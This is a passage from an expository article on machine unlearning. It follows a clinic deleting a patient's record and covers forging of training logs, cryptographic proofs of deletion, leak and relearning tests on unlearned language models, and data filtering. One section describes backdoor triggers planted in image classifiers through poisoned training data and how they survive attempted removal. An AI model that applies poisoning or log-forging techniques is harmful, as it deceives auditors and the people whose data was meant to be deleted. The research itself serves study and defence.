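A model can fail the test even when nothing about the deleted record survives. Suppose a model is the total of its records plus a random number. If the records are 2, 4 and 9 and the random number is 0.3, the model is 15.3. To delete the 9, the clinic subtracts it and publishes 6.3. Retraining would give 6 plus a new random number, which has the same probability distribution as the published model, so the subtraction is exact unlearning. Someone who sees only 6.3 can learn nothing about the 9. But an attacker who has the old model and the record can compute 15.3 − 9 = 6.3 and recognise the published model. SISA would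 also fail, because most of its networks stay the same after a deletion, while full retraining would replace them all.

Brimhall and colleagues tested three heuristic methods and one certified method on an image classifier, comparing only the models' behaviour, without rerunning the deletion. Their attacker picked out the unlearned model more than 60% of the time for every size of forget set, and every time when the forget set was a whole class of images. The heuristic methods often overcorrected, so that the models showed fewer signs of training on the deleted images than a model that had never been trained on them.

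Adding noise to a model's answers can be enough to pass a weaker version of the test, in which the attacker can question the models but not see their weights. In the construction that Brimhall and colleagues analyse, the clinic keeps the old model and responds to a deletion only by drawing fresh noise. The noise must be very large, because each answer reveals a little and the attacker can ask many questions. If each answer has an ε of 0.01, the total after 1,000 questions may be as high as 10, which allows the odds to change by a factor of 22,000.

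This procedure does the same thing whatever the attacker asks it to delete, so its answers must resemble both those of a model retrained without Ana's data and those of a model retrained without anyone's. A model retrained on no data is an untrained network, so the clinic's model can be no more useful than an untrained one. Brimhall and colleagues stress that they have proved this loss of usefulness only for noise added to the answers, and that noise added during training may do better.

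They suggest relaxing the test, for example by not giving the attacker the old model, in which case a sufficiently strict certificate might be enough. Lu, Sekhari and Sridharan (2025), in *System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms*, similarly object to the usual standard of matching a model retrained without the deleted data. That standard is meant to protect against a worst-case attacker who can also recover all of the retained data, which few real attackers can do.

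### The price in accuracy

Even a clinic with all its data and unlimited computing power loses accuracy when it deletes records. Regehr, Kamath and Lowy (2026), in *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses*, calculate how much. Their result covers models whose loss is shaped like a smooth bowl with a single lowest point, which includes ridge regression but not neural networks. For n records, m deletions and d weights, the best achievable error above that of a perfect model is roughly

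1/n + (m/n)² × e^(−2ε/(d+2))

The first term comes from having limited data and the second from the deletions. Retraining gives the same expression without the exponential factor. For the clinic's 10,000 records, deleting Ana's record adds 0.00000001 to an error of 0.0001. Deleting 1,000 patients' records adds 0.01 in the worst case, a hundred times the original error.

A weaker guarantee could recover some of this accuracy by letting the new model keep some of what was learned from the deleted records. But with 1,000 weights and ε = 1, the exponential factor is 0.998, so almost none is recovered. Halving the loss would take an ε of about 347, which guarantees nothing in practice. Regehr and colleagues prove the limit by constructing many datasets that differ only in records a single request could remove. After the deletion, the datasets are identical, so a procedure with a small ε must treat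 them almost alike and can't retain the information that distinguished them.

### Why retraining escapes

Each of these limits depends on a restriction that retraining either avoids or already satisfies:

| Limit | Restriction the proof needs | Why it doesn't rule out retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Forget-only unlearning (Radić and colleagues) | The procedure has only the model and the forget set, and training has discarded information that the deletion needs | Retraining uses the retained data |
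| Storage (Cherapanamjeri and colleagues) | The procedure must handle any number of deletions | Retraining keeps the whole dataset |
| Order of training (Yu and colleagues) | The procedure is gradient ascent on the forget set, and the model is a linear regression trained in stages | Retraining starts from new weights |
| Deterministic deletion (Brimhall and colleagues) | Training is random, the deletion is not, and the attacker has the old model | Retraining makes new random choices |
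| Noisy answers (Brimhall and colleagues) | The model stays the same, and the attacker can ask a great many questions | Retraining replaces the model |
| Accuracy (Regehr and colleagues) | The loss is a smooth bowl, and ε is not much larger than the number of weights | Retraining already comes close to the best possible accuracy |

None of the proofs sets a minimum on computing time. They limit what a procedure can do with too little information, too little storage or no randomness. A procedure that has enough information and storage, and can use randomness, might still be much faster than retraining. Even for bowl-shaped losses, Regehr and colleagues leave open whether a procedure could reach the best possible accuracy without going through the whole dataset.

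## The case that forgetting cannot be read from the weights

Retraining escapes all of these limits, but a patient who has asked for deletion still has to take the clinic's word that it retrained. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that even if the clinic gave Ana its new weights, no inspection of them could show whether it had retrained without her record, because training with or without a record can produce the same weights. If they are right, whether a network has forgotten Ana depends on how it was trained, and two networks with identical weights could differ in this respect.

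### The same weights from different data

Suppose another patient, Beatriz, has the same record as Ana once their names are removed. The clinic trained on Ana's record and set Beatriz's aside. If it had used Beatriz's instead, every gradient and the final weights would have been the same. When Ana asks for deletion, the clinic could leave its network unchanged and claim that it had trained on Beatriz's record. Thudi and colleagues compare this to a castle built with borrowed Lego bricks, where a friend who wants a brick back can be given an identical one from someone else without changing the castle.

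Different records can also produce the same weights. Developers usually compute each step of gradient descent on a small random batch of records, and only the batch's average gradient changes the weights. Suppose a network has a single weight and a batch contains two records whose gradients are 1 and 3. Their average is 2, so with a step size of 0.1 the weight falls by 0.2. Two other records with gradients of 2 and 2 would lower it by the same amount, so no one can tell from the new weight alone which pair the clinic used.

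*Forging* means explaining a network's weights with training data other than the data that produced them. To explain a whole training run, the substitute data must produce the same weights at every step. This was easy for the model that learned an average, where the records 0 and 2 had the same effect as 1 and 1. In a neural network, the gradients change in a more complicated way as the weights change, so two batches that give the same gradient at one step will usually give different gradients at the next.

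The counterexample from Guo and colleagues showed that weights very close to the retrained ones can still reveal a record. Forging creates the opposite problem for any definition of unlearning based on the distance between weights. If a network counts as having forgotten Ana whenever training without her record could have produced its weights, then the clinic's old network has already forgotten her, although the clinic has done nothing.

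An (ε, δ) certificate doesn't have this flaw, because it compares how probable a result is under two procedures. Suppose one setting of the weights comes up in one training run out of a thousand with Ana's record, and in one out of a billion without it. It can arise either way, but anyone who sees it has good reason to think that the clinic used her record. The two probabilities depend on the procedures, and nobody can work them out from the weights alone. Thudi and colleagues write that their result invalidates all existing approximate methods, which is too strong for the certified ones. They accept that certified methods have rigorous guarantees, but they also want a check that the owner ran the certified algorithm.

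### Why a training log does not settle it

The clinic could instead show an inspector a log of the retraining, with the weights before each step and the batch it used. The inspector repeats each step from the logged weights and accepts it if

distance between the recomputed weights and the next logged weights ≤ ε

This ε is a tolerance for rounding and is unrelated to the ε of a certificate. Some tolerance is usually necessary because a computer rounds after every addition, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and the software may add the numbers in a different order each time.

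Researchers first proposed such logs as a defence against model theft. A thief has only the final weights and would have to invent a whole training history. The clinic already has a genuine log, and only some of its steps used Ana's record. If other records could reproduce those steps to within ε, the clinic could substitute them in the log and pass inspection without changing the weights. Thudi and colleagues considered a rule against altering logs, but an owner could get around it by writing a second log.

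They also prove that other records can account for the steps if the batches are large enough. For a random batch of b records,

Pr[the update differs from the population average by more than ε] ≤ σ² / (b × ε²)

where σ² measures how much the updates from single records vary. As b grows, all batches lead to nearly the same update, and it matters less and less who is in them. For any tolerance above zero, large enough batches make it almost certain that a separate dataset from the same population could account for the whole run.

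These batches may have to be very large. If σ is 0.01, batches of 10,000 records bring the bound down to 1% for a tolerance of 0.001. For a tolerance of one millionth, the same bound requires batches of 10 billion. In the strongest version of the theorem, the owner can also choose the batch size and collect unlimited new records. However, a selected batch can match better than a random one. In an experiment with a small network for handwritten digits, Thudi and colleagues found batches of 1,000 images that left out a given image and still reproduced the logged step to within about 0.000001. They did not compare this mismatch with ordinary rounding noise.

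### How closely other data can match a step

Baluta, Nikolic and colleagues (2023), in *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, object that approximate matches should not count. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, summarise the reasoning that an inspector with the original software, hardware and random seeds can repeat the arithmetic exactly, so any error is a sign of foul play and a forger would need an exact match.

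Exact matches are hard to find when a network has many weights. In the example with one weight, the replacement gradients only had to add up to 4. With two weights, the original gradients might be (1, 5) and (3, 1), and the replacements would have to add up to 4 for the first weight and 6 for the second. With 60,000 weights, the replacements must meet 60,000 such conditions at once. Baluta and colleagues devised a quick test for whether a logged step is provably unforgeable, and every step they sampled passed, including steps that the earlier method had classed as forgeable. They also found that small mismatches grow during training until the final networks are noticeably different.

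Suliman and colleagues consider a tolerance of zero unrealistic, because an inspector often won't have the original hardware, so they measured the size of the ordinary noise. They trained four networks, with between 1,601 and 5.7 million weights, and repeated each logged step ten times. At 32 bits per number, the repetitions on the original hardware differed from the log by at most about 0.000001.

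Earlier forging methods did much worse. When they had to replace every record in a batch, the mismatch was at least 10,000 times the largest noise at 32 bits and about 100 times the noise in the 16-bit format BF16. Replacing a single record was easier, but the mismatch varied from about ten times to nearly 100,000 times the noise. Some mismatches fell to the level of the noise, but only in BF16 with one record replaced in a batch of 100.

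The results for single records vary because a record that the network already predicts well has a tiny gradient, so almost any other well-predicted record can replace it. Early in training, most records still have large gradients. The clinic used Ana's record once in every pass through the data, so a false log would have to survive inspection at the early steps as well as the late ones. Her record is probably harder to replace than most because her condition is rare.

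The tolerance is also hard for the inspector to set in practice. For the digit network, repeating a step on the same type of graphics processor gave an error of about 10⁻⁸, but on a different type the error could reach 10⁻⁶. An inspector who had measured only the first figure would reject an honest clinic that used the other type. A looser tolerance avoids this but makes forgery easier.

Suliman and colleagues also asked whether invented records, from outside the dataset, could match a step exactly. They proved that in networks where every unit connects to every unit of the next layer, no two different records have the same gradient, so nobody can exactly forge a batch of one. Larger batches can have infinitely many alternatives if features can be any real numbers. Features in actual data are more restricted. For example, a pixel value in a standard image is a whole number from 0 to 255,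 and a patient's age can't be negative. No one knows an efficient way to find alternatives that respect such limits, and Suliman and colleagues conjecture that the task may be computationally infeasible.

Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, calculate how much of the space of possible records could stand in for a given one. If a substitute's gradient must match to within ε, then for small ε the volume of possible substitutes is at most about

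ε^((d − r)/2)

up to a constant factor. Here d is the number of features in a record, and r is roughly the number of directions in which a record can change with little effect on its gradient. For linear regression r is 2. With 100 features and ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.01⁴⁹, or 10⁻⁹⁸. The same scaling holds for batches. Dixit and colleagues conclude that a record drawn at random would almost never serve, and that a forger would have to use untypical data, which statistical tests could pick out.

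This does not contradict the theorem of Thudi and colleagues, which fixes the tolerance and lets the batches grow. But volume can be a poor guide to real datasets, because the bound on probability assumes that the data are spread out, and real records repeat. Beatriz's record is a single point with no volume, yet it replaces Ana's perfectly and does not look odd. A substitute also does not have to resemble the original. Dixit and colleagues construct a loss for which two records that are far apart have almost the same gradient.

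### Which part of the argument survives

In practice, forging is a much smaller threat than the 2021 theorem suggests. An inspector who has the whole log, knows the noise level and can repeat every step would catch the published methods in nearly all the conditions Suliman and colleagues tested. The exception, single records in low-precision training, matters because developers often train large models at low precision. Repeating every step also takes about as much computation as the original training, which Suliman and colleagues think may be impossible for large language models.

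The point about definitions doesn't depend on how hard forging is, because Beatriz's case doesn't require a clever search. Whether the clinic trained on Ana's record is a fact about the past that the weights don't necessarily preserve.

A network's weights can still be evidence. Llama 3.1 70B can produce a nearly perfect copy of *Harry Potter*. Its weights could have come from training on other data, but nobody would believe that. Weights can therefore refute a claim of deletion much more easily than they can confirm one, except in cases such as a network whose weights are all zero.

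Forging also tends to be easiest when there is least to forget. Thudi and colleagues suggest that a training run reveals little about its particular records if other data could easily account for it. If Ana only wants the weights to reveal nothing about her beyond what other patients' records imply, Beatriz's case shouldn't worry her, because a network trained honestly on Beatriz's record would reveal exactly as much about Ana. This reasoning has to consider the whole run, though. Late in training, Ana's gradient may be tiny because the network has already memorised her outcome, so a record that is easy to replace at that stage may still have left a trace.

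### Proving that a computation took place

Since forgetting concerns the process, Thudi and colleagues recommend verified computation, in which the owner proves that it ran a particular algorithm. A plain log also exposes every patient's record to the inspector. A *zero-knowledge proof* avoids this by showing that a computation was correct without revealing the data or the weights.

The clinic first publishes a *commitment* to its data and weights, a short fingerprint computed from them. Finding other data with the same fingerprint is computationally infeasible, so the clinic can't swap the data later. It then writes out the training as a list of additions and multiplications and produces a proof that it did them correctly on the committed data. Ana's computer can check the proof without seeing the data.

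Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues (2022), in *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning*, built a system of this kind for deletion. The clinic keeps one list of fingerprints for records in use and another for deleted records. To delete Ana's record, it moves the record's fingerprint to the second list, runs an agreed unlearning procedure and proves that it did both correctly. Ana also gets a short proof that the fingerprint is on the second list. At every later update, the clinic must prove that it has not put back any record on that list, so Ana or an auditor she trusts has to keep checking.

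Such proofs require a lot of computation. Eisenhofer and colleagues measured how much on a server with 256 gigabytes of memory, using 100 artificial records with ten features each. Training made three passes through the data, and each deletion removed ten records.

| What the server proved | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|
| Training a linear regression | 4 min 32 s | 1 min 36 s |
| Deletion from it by retraining | 4 min 58 s | 1 min 48 s |
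| Deletion from it by gradient ascent | 53 s | 20 s |
| Training a network with four hidden units | 24 min 16 s | 6 min 42 s |

That was the largest network they tried. The times also grow with the amount of data. For a linear regression on 554 records with six features each, the proof of training took 13 minutes and 36 seconds.

*zkUnlearner* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the committed dataset fixed and adds a hidden row of bits, one for each record. Only records marked 1 count in the gradient. Each new row is combined with the previous one so that a 0 can never turn back into a 1, which prevents a deleted record from returning. For a network with four inputs, four hidden units and four outputs, one training step on 50 records took 0.94 seconds to prove and 0.2 seconds to check on an ordinary desktop processor, after 8.9 seconds of setup. Proving time grows in proportion to the number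 of steps, so 1,000 steps would take about 16 minutes, while checking time stays the same. Wang and colleagues also cite a 2024 proof system for training deep networks, so the field is not limited to these sizes.

Even with a proof that every step was correct, the clinic could still forge by picking batches that suit it. Wang and colleagues therefore propose selecting the batches with a cryptographic random function, which also produces a proof that the selection was random. With 1,024 records and batches of ten, a clinic could otherwise choose from about 3 × 10²³ batches, but the random function limits it to the 103 it is given in each pass.

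*Trusted hardware* is another option. A protected area of a chip runs the training, and the chip signs a statement of what it ran. Eisenhofer and colleagues describe a system by Weng and others that uses this method to retrain SISA shards on Intel chips. Ana would then have to trust the manufacturer. Protected areas have had limited memory and work poorly with the graphics processors that most training uses, and attackers can sometimes infer what happens inside them from side effects such as timing.

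*Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhu and Liu, 2026) points out that evidence about the unlearning process depends on signals planted beforehand, compatible algorithms, retained records or supporting infrastructure.

### What a valid proof leaves open

A valid proof establishes that a named computation ran on the committed data and produced the committed weights, but Ana might reasonably want to know several things it doesn't cover.

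Ana might want to know that no copy of her record remains, but the proof can't show this. The fingerprint covers only the exact entry, and changing one letter gives a different fingerprint. Eisenhofer and colleagues give every record its own identifier, so a dishonest clinic could enter Ana's data again under an invented name and the proof would still be valid. They leave this problem out of scope. A public register of all additions could reveal exact copies, but it couldn't distinguish an invented patient from a real one who happens to have the same entries. A paraphrase of a deleted document in a language model's training data would also go undetected, because its fingerprint would differ from the original's.

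Wang and colleagues add a check that flags any record whose gradient is very close to the deleted one's. It takes 0.62 seconds for a batch of 50. They leave open what to do with a flagged record. If it is Beatriz's, deleting it at Ana's request would override Beatriz's wishes, and people could sabotage a model by requesting deletions that also remove other people's data. If Beatriz's record stays, Wang and colleagues say that the influence of Ana's record persists. By the standard of retraining, though, the remaining influence is Beatriz's, and the clinic has done what Ana asked.

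The proof also can't show that the clinic destroyed the old network. It covers a computation that took place, and keeping a copy on another disk doesn't change that computation. It doesn't show that the clinic's doctors are using the new network either. For that, the clinic would have to attach a further proof to each prediction, showing that the committed weights produced it.

Even honest retraining may fail to protect Ana if other people react to the network before she leaves. Suppose it predicts a high risk for patients with her condition only because of her record. Her two sisters see this and have their own records deleted, and then Ana has hers deleted. The clinic retrains without any of them, but the sisters' records are missing because of Ana's, so the remaining data still carries a trace of her record. *Forget Unlearning* shows that when people request deletions after seeing published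 models, the records become interdependent and retraining no longer guarantees the deleted person's privacy.

Finally, the proof does not show that the deletion procedure works. In the tests by Eisenhofer and colleagues, gradient ascent was the deletion method that took the least computation to prove. A valid proof would assure Ana that the clinic had run gradient ascent on her record exactly as agreed, but she still would not know whether it had removed anything.

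## Do fast unlearning methods remove information or hide it?

Gradient ascent, like most unlearning methods proposed for large language models, is a heuristic. Defenders cite benchmarks on which the best of these methods score almost the same as retraining. Critics reply that the deleted material comes back too easily for the model to have lost it.

Further training can teach any model the material again, so relearning it proves little on its own. A better test compares how much training the unlearned model needs with how much a model that never saw the material needs. If the unlearned model needs ten steps and the other needs a thousand, the unlearned model must have kept something useful. If both need a thousand, the method has done about as well as retraining without the material, at least against this way of recovering it.

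Benchmarks usually look only at what the model says. *UnlearningSoup* (2026), for example, rates each unlearned model by combining a score for erasing with a score for retention:

quality = √((erasing² + retention²) / 2)

If both scores run from 0 to 1, a model that has erased nothing and retained everything still gets 0.71. A language model provides a second rating by grading the answers for fluency, relevance, hallucination and correctness.

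### Good scores and different questions

In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts and Microsoft examined whether good scores hold up when the questions change. They used TOFU, a popular benchmark with 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a Meta model with about 3 billion weights, on all 4,000 answers, then used six methods to make it forget two, ten or twenty of the authors.

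Four of the methods change the weights. NPO and SimNPO make the old answers less likely, AltPO also makes plausible alternatives more likely, and RMU disturbs the model's internal states on the forgotten material. The other two change only the prompt. SPUL adds a short list of trained numbers to it, and ICUL adds worked examples, including a wrong answer to the forgotten question.

The main benchmark score, forget quality, is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the model's behaviour on the forgotten questions with that of a model trained only on the other authors. A score near 1 means the test found no difference between the two models, and a score near 0 means they clearly differ.

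| Method | Forget quality, 2 authors | 10 authors | 20 authors | Leak rate, 2 authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 0.965 | 0.942 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 0.924 | 0.984 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 0.988 | 0.994 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 0.466 | 0.581 | 84.3% |
| SPUL (prompt only) | 0.266 | 0.006 | 0.001 | not tested |
| ICUL (prompt only) | 0.405 | 0.088 | 0.006 | not tested |
| No unlearning | – | – | – | 87.5% |

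To measure the leak rate, Gupta and colleagues had a second language model ask each of the 40 forgotten questions in eight styles, rephrasing it when an attempt failed. A third model scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how much of the correct answer it revealed, and anything above 0.2 counted as a leak. The best method lowered the leak rate by only 14.7 percentage points. Multiple-choice questions produced the fewest leaks, at 45% for AltPO, while one of the open styles reached 95% for RMU.

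The researchers left the prompt-based methods out of this test because they had already failed on plain questions. SPUL also hurt the model's performance on the material it should have kept, where it scored 0.23, compared with about 0.5 for the methods that change the weights. The fall in forget quality as the number of authors grows may come partly from the test itself, because more questions make the same difference easier to detect, which tends to lower the p-value.

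The leak rates probably overstate how much the models remembered. The SimNPO model, which had a near-perfect score of 0.999, correctly named Kuwait City as the birthplace of the author Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, and the AltPO model correctly identified him as male. A model that had never seen TOFU might have guessed both. Gupta and colleagues give no leak rate for such a model, which would be the most useful comparison.

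The scoring was also unreliable. One of the researchers checked ten decisions by hand and found three wrong. In one case, the question was about an author whose father was a florist and whose mother was a game developer. The model made up an architect and a journalist as the parents, and the scoring model still counted the answer as a leak.

But guessing can't explain all the leaks. The NPO model reproduced word for word a 27-word sentence about how one author's parents had influenced his writing, so that sentence must have remained somewhere in the weights.

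The same 40 questions in seven other languages produced only 33 leaks in 1,116 answers (2.95%). German had the highest rate, at 10%, and Arabic, Hindi and Japanese had none. This is weak evidence of forgetting, because the researchers did not rephrase the questions and counted a leak only if the answer shared enough words with the reference answer. If the reference was in English, a correct answer in Japanese would share almost none. The researchers also report no results in these languages for the model before unlearning. It had learned about the authors in English, so it might have done poorly in other languages even then.

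The leak tests cover one small model and two authors. *Leak@k*, which studies three benchmarks including TOFU, finds a similar weakness without clever questioning. Standard tests always take the model's most likely next token, whereas a chatbot usually picks tokens at random in proportion to their probability. Seemingly forgotten material often reappears when a model answers this way. If each answer has a 5% chance of revealing a fact, the chance that at least one of 50 answers reveals it is 92%.

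### How quickly the material comes back

In 2024, Deeb and Roger retrained unlearned models on some of the removed facts and recovered 88% of the original accuracy on other, independent facts. The same year, *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* showed that rounding the weights to 4 bits could be enough to recover removed knowledge. With methods that also protect the model's general performance, the model retained on average 21% of the targeted knowledge before rounding and 83% after. These methods had changed the weights so little that rounding often cancelled the change.

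In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) used a model that had never seen the material as the comparison. They trained one small language model, with 100 million weights, on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and another on the English alone. The second model is what perfect deletion of the Korean would produce.

They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model's outputs on both languages, until the difference was close to zero. No unlearning method could realistically match the behaviour more closely. As a control, they trained a new network with random starting weights to imitate the same outputs.

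Finally, they trained all three on Korean for up to 500 steps. The formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the English-only model, while the network that had started from random weights learned it about as fast as the English-only model. A second experiment, with multiplication and division in place of Korean, gave the same result. The formerly bilingual model must therefore have kept something useful for learning Korean in its weights, although its outputs no longer showed it.

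The bilingual model relearned quickly even though its outputs already matched a retrained model's almost perfectly. This is stronger evidence than a high leak rate. A defender of heuristic methods could answer Gupta and colleagues by training the model they tested against more kinds of question, which would bring its outputs closer to a retrained model's.

### A trigger that survives its removal

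Bhattacharjee and colleagues made a similar comparison using a *backdoor*, a hidden rule that an attacker plants in a network through its training data. They put a trigger on 450 of 45,000 training photographs from CIFAR-10 and gave those photographs a false label. They tried three triggers: a small white square, a faint noise pattern and a slight warping of the image. After training, the network gave the false label to 94.6% of test images with the square, 99.9% with the noise and 77.1% with the warping.

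In their main test, Bhattacharjee and colleagues assumed that the defender had found only 45 of the 450 poisoned images. They looked for the directions in the network's internal states that best separated these 45 from clean images, and changed the weights of one layer to remove those directions. The triggers' success rates fell to 1.5%, 7.8% and 5.5%, and accuracy on clean images fell by at most 0.2 percentage points.

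Retraining without the 45 images did far worse. The triggers still worked 94.8%, 99.9% and 76.1% of the time, because the other 405 poisoned images remained in the training data and taught the new network the same rule. As a deletion of 45 records, this was perfect, and nothing of their influence remained. The defender wanted to remove the rule, though, and the request named only a tenth of the images that taught it. (Ana's sisters create the same problem for her if she wants the network to be unable to infer her condition.)

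The edit had mostly hidden the rule. Bhattacharjee and colleagues further trained both the edited networks and networks that had never seen a poisoned image, using 8 poisoned and 120 clean images in each step. They also tested a simplified version of SalUn, a heuristic method that gives the forget set random labels and changes only the weights that affect it most. The table shows how often each trigger worked.

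| Trigger | Network | Before | 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White square | Edited layer | 1% | 3% | 98% | 99% |
| White square | SalUn | 0% | 1% | 87% | 91% |
| White square | Never poisoned | 1% | 1% | 4% | 20% |
| Noise pattern | Edited layer | 9% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Noise pattern | SalUn | 0% | 0% | 50% | 88% |
| Noise pattern | Never poisoned | 0% | 1% | 88% | 98% |
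| Warping | Edited layer | 6% | 10% | 66% | 91% |
| Warping | SalUn | 2% | 2% | 6% | 38% |
| Warping | Never poisoned | 1% | 2% | 8% | 49% |

The edited network recovers the noise pattern after one step, when the clean network is still at 1%, which shows that the edited network had kept it. Recovery after ten steps would not be evidence of this, because any network learns the pattern within five to ten steps.

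Fast relearning is good evidence that a network has kept something, but slow relearning doesn't prove that it has lost it. After unlearning with SalUn, a network relearned the white square quickly but relearned the other two triggers no faster than the clean network did. Bhattacharjee and colleagues then froze every layer except the last and fitted a new last layer to the poisoned training images. The triggers worked again in 79% to 100% of cases. The same procedure on the clean network gave 1.5% for the square, 58% for the noise pattern and 2.4% for the warping. SalUn had therefore left the triggers in the earlier layers.

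Retraining worked once the defender had a more complete list of poisoned images. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used the 45 known images to find 675 other suspicious ones, removed all of them and retrained. The search found nearly all of the remaining images with the square or the noise pattern, and after retraining those triggers worked 1.0% and 0.2% of the time. The retrained networks also relearned these two triggers about as slowly as clean networks learned them. With warping, the search missed about a third of the poisoned images, and the trigger still worked 17.1% of the time.

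### Slightly altered images

An unlearned image network can also have *residual knowledge*, which means that it recognises slightly altered versions of a forgotten image more often than a retrained network does. Hsu and colleagues found this for more than 7% of the forgotten images on CIFAR-10, using changes too small for people to notice. They reduced the effect by training the network further with a penalty for recognising such altered images.

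They also prove a theorem which they describe as showing that disagreement between the two networks is inevitable for inputs with many dimensions, such as photographs. It assumes that the unlearned and the retrained network give different answers on at least half of all possible inputs. For an (ε, δ)-certified deletion, the probability that they disagree on a given image or a slightly altered version of it is then at least

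(2δ / (1 − e^−ε)) × (a factor that approaches 1 as the number of dimensions grows)

With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, this minimum is at most about 0.00003, or one in 32,000. That is hardly a threat to a strict certificate, and the minimum disappears when δ = 0. The theorem also covers disagreement in either direction, including cases where only the retrained network recognises the image. Two networks retrained from different random weights would probably disagree on some altered images too. The measured 7% is therefore better evidence of leftover information than the theorem.

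### Many requests in a row

A company would have to handle deletion requests for as long as it used a model. Shi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Plasticity Collapse in Continual Machine Unlearning*, tested five heuristic methods on image networks with long sequences of requests. Each request covered a random 1% of the training images in one series and a whole class in the other.

With random images, all five methods became less effective. By the last request, the network's accuracy on the images it was supposed to forget averaged 33.2% higher than when the same method handled a single request. The network may still have forgotten them, since one retrained without them would also get many right by learning from similar images. Shi and colleagues compare their results with a single deletion instead of with retraining.

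The results for whole classes are easier to interpret, since a network that has never seen a class can't name it. Three of the methods again became less effective over time. With SalUn and a related method that uses random labels, the network stopped recognising some classes, then recognised them again during later requests. For SalUn, this happened to most of the classes deleted between the 35th and the 60th request. The network had not seen those classes again, so by the data-processing inequality the later training could not have supplied the missing information, which must have remained in the weights.

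Shi and colleagues explain both problems by the way successive requests push on the weights. Requests often push along some of the same directions. In a linear model, and in networks that behave almost like one, they prove that t requests multiply any part of the weights along a shared direction by at least

(1 + ρ)^t

where ρ measures how far the push to forget outweighs the pull of the retained data in that direction. If ρ is 0.05, the factor after 60 requests is almost 19. To keep the weights from running away, later updates must either avoid the shared directions, which makes new deletions less effective, or push back along them, which can undo old ones.

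The theorem proves only the growth, and only if the shared directions stay the same and forgetting outweighs retention in them. It doesn't prove that this growth leads to the two failures, but the measurements are consistent with that argument. As new deletions became less effective, the updates became smaller and turned away from the shared direction. Around the requests where old classes returned, the updates switched back and forth along that direction.

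### Copying the outputs into a new network

The control in the experiment with Korean suggests a way to remove the information that fast methods leave behind. The new network imitated the same outputs as the bilingual one but did not relearn Korean quickly, because it never had the bilingual model's weights. Training one network to imitate another's outputs is called *distillation*, and developers already use it to make smaller, cheaper models.

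In the control, the network imitated a model that had never seen Korean. Outside an experiment, nobody has such a model to copy. Lee and colleagues therefore applied one of three heuristic methods to the bilingual model and trained a new network to imitate the suppressed model. This training may include Korean text, but the new network learns to copy the suppressed model's responses to the text rather than to predict it. In both the language and the arithmetic experiments, the new networks resisted relearning much better than the models they had copied. In some cases they were nearly as slow to learn the material as a network trained without it.

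However, distillation needs a good suppressed model to start from. In the arithmetic experiment, the model RMU produced still solved 6.8% of the problems it was meant to forget, and only 62% of those it was meant to keep. Another method, which pushes the model towards a uniform guess on the material to be forgotten, reduced the first figure to 1.3% and kept the second at 80%. Distillation helped less after RMU than after this method.

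A completely new network costs about as much to train as the original, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the suppressed model instead of replacing it:

damaged weights = (1 − α) × suppressed weights + α × β × random noise

When α is 0, the weights stay the same, and when α and β are both 1, the network restarts from random weights. The researchers then trained the damaged network to imitate the suppressed one until it recovered at least 95% of its performance on the retained material or completed one pass through the training data. The more the network was damaged, the better it resisted relearning and the longer the repair took.

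At its strongest setting, the method was as resistant as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60% to 80% of the computation. It also required labels for only 0.01% of the training data, whereas retraining requires someone to find every document to be removed. For a company with trillions of tokens, the reduction in labeling may matter more than the reduction in computation.

Lee and colleagues obtained weaker results with Gemma-2-2B, an existing Google model with about 2 billion weights. They tried to remove knowledge covered by WMDP, a set of questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge about weapons. In every comparison, adding distillation to a method made the model more resistant than using that method alone, but its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, was 4.88% lower on average. Some other methods balanced resistance and general performance about as well. Lee and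 colleagues suspect that they trained too little, since the distillation text amounted to 0.015% of the model's original training data.

These experiments make it hard to argue that a trained network can never lose a skill while keeping the others, but they don't show that it can do so with little compute. The fast methods took few training steps but left the skill recoverable, while the version that matched retraining used more than half as much compute as retraining did.

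### Leaving the material out before training

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, avoided the problem by filtering the text before training. They trained several language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. Some models were trained on the full data, and others on data without documents about biology that could help someone make a weapon.

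The filter started with a list of key terms. More than 90% of documents contained too few of these terms to need a closer look and went straight into the training data. In the simpler and stricter version, the filter removed all the rest, 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training. In the other version, a small language model also checked the flagged documents in the final stage and put the harmless ones back. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

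The filtered models did poorly on the WMDP biology questions and showed no loss in unrelated abilities. They resisted relearning through up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of related text. According to O'Brien and colleagues, safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within several hundred steps, and filtering was more than ten times as resistant as the safeguards they tested. The 300 million tokens are only about 1/1,800 of the text used to train the model, so relearning still takes far less compute than training a new model.

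A filtered model can also use the missing information if it appears in the prompt, for example through a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues added a second safeguard that helped against this, but none of their defences withstood further training combined with information in the prompt.

Filtering helps a developer who knows before training what the model should not learn. Ana's clinic had no reason to leave out her record when it trained its network, and it would have to retrain the network to filter the record out now.

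## What outputs and internal states can show about a deletion

Suppose the clinic uses a fast unlearning method on Ana's record instead of retraining, and asks an auditor to check the result. The easiest check is to send the new network some patient records and look at its predictions. The predictions can show that the deletion failed, but no number of them can prove that it worked. The auditor can learn more from the network's internal states if there is something to compare them with.

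### Identical outputs from different networks

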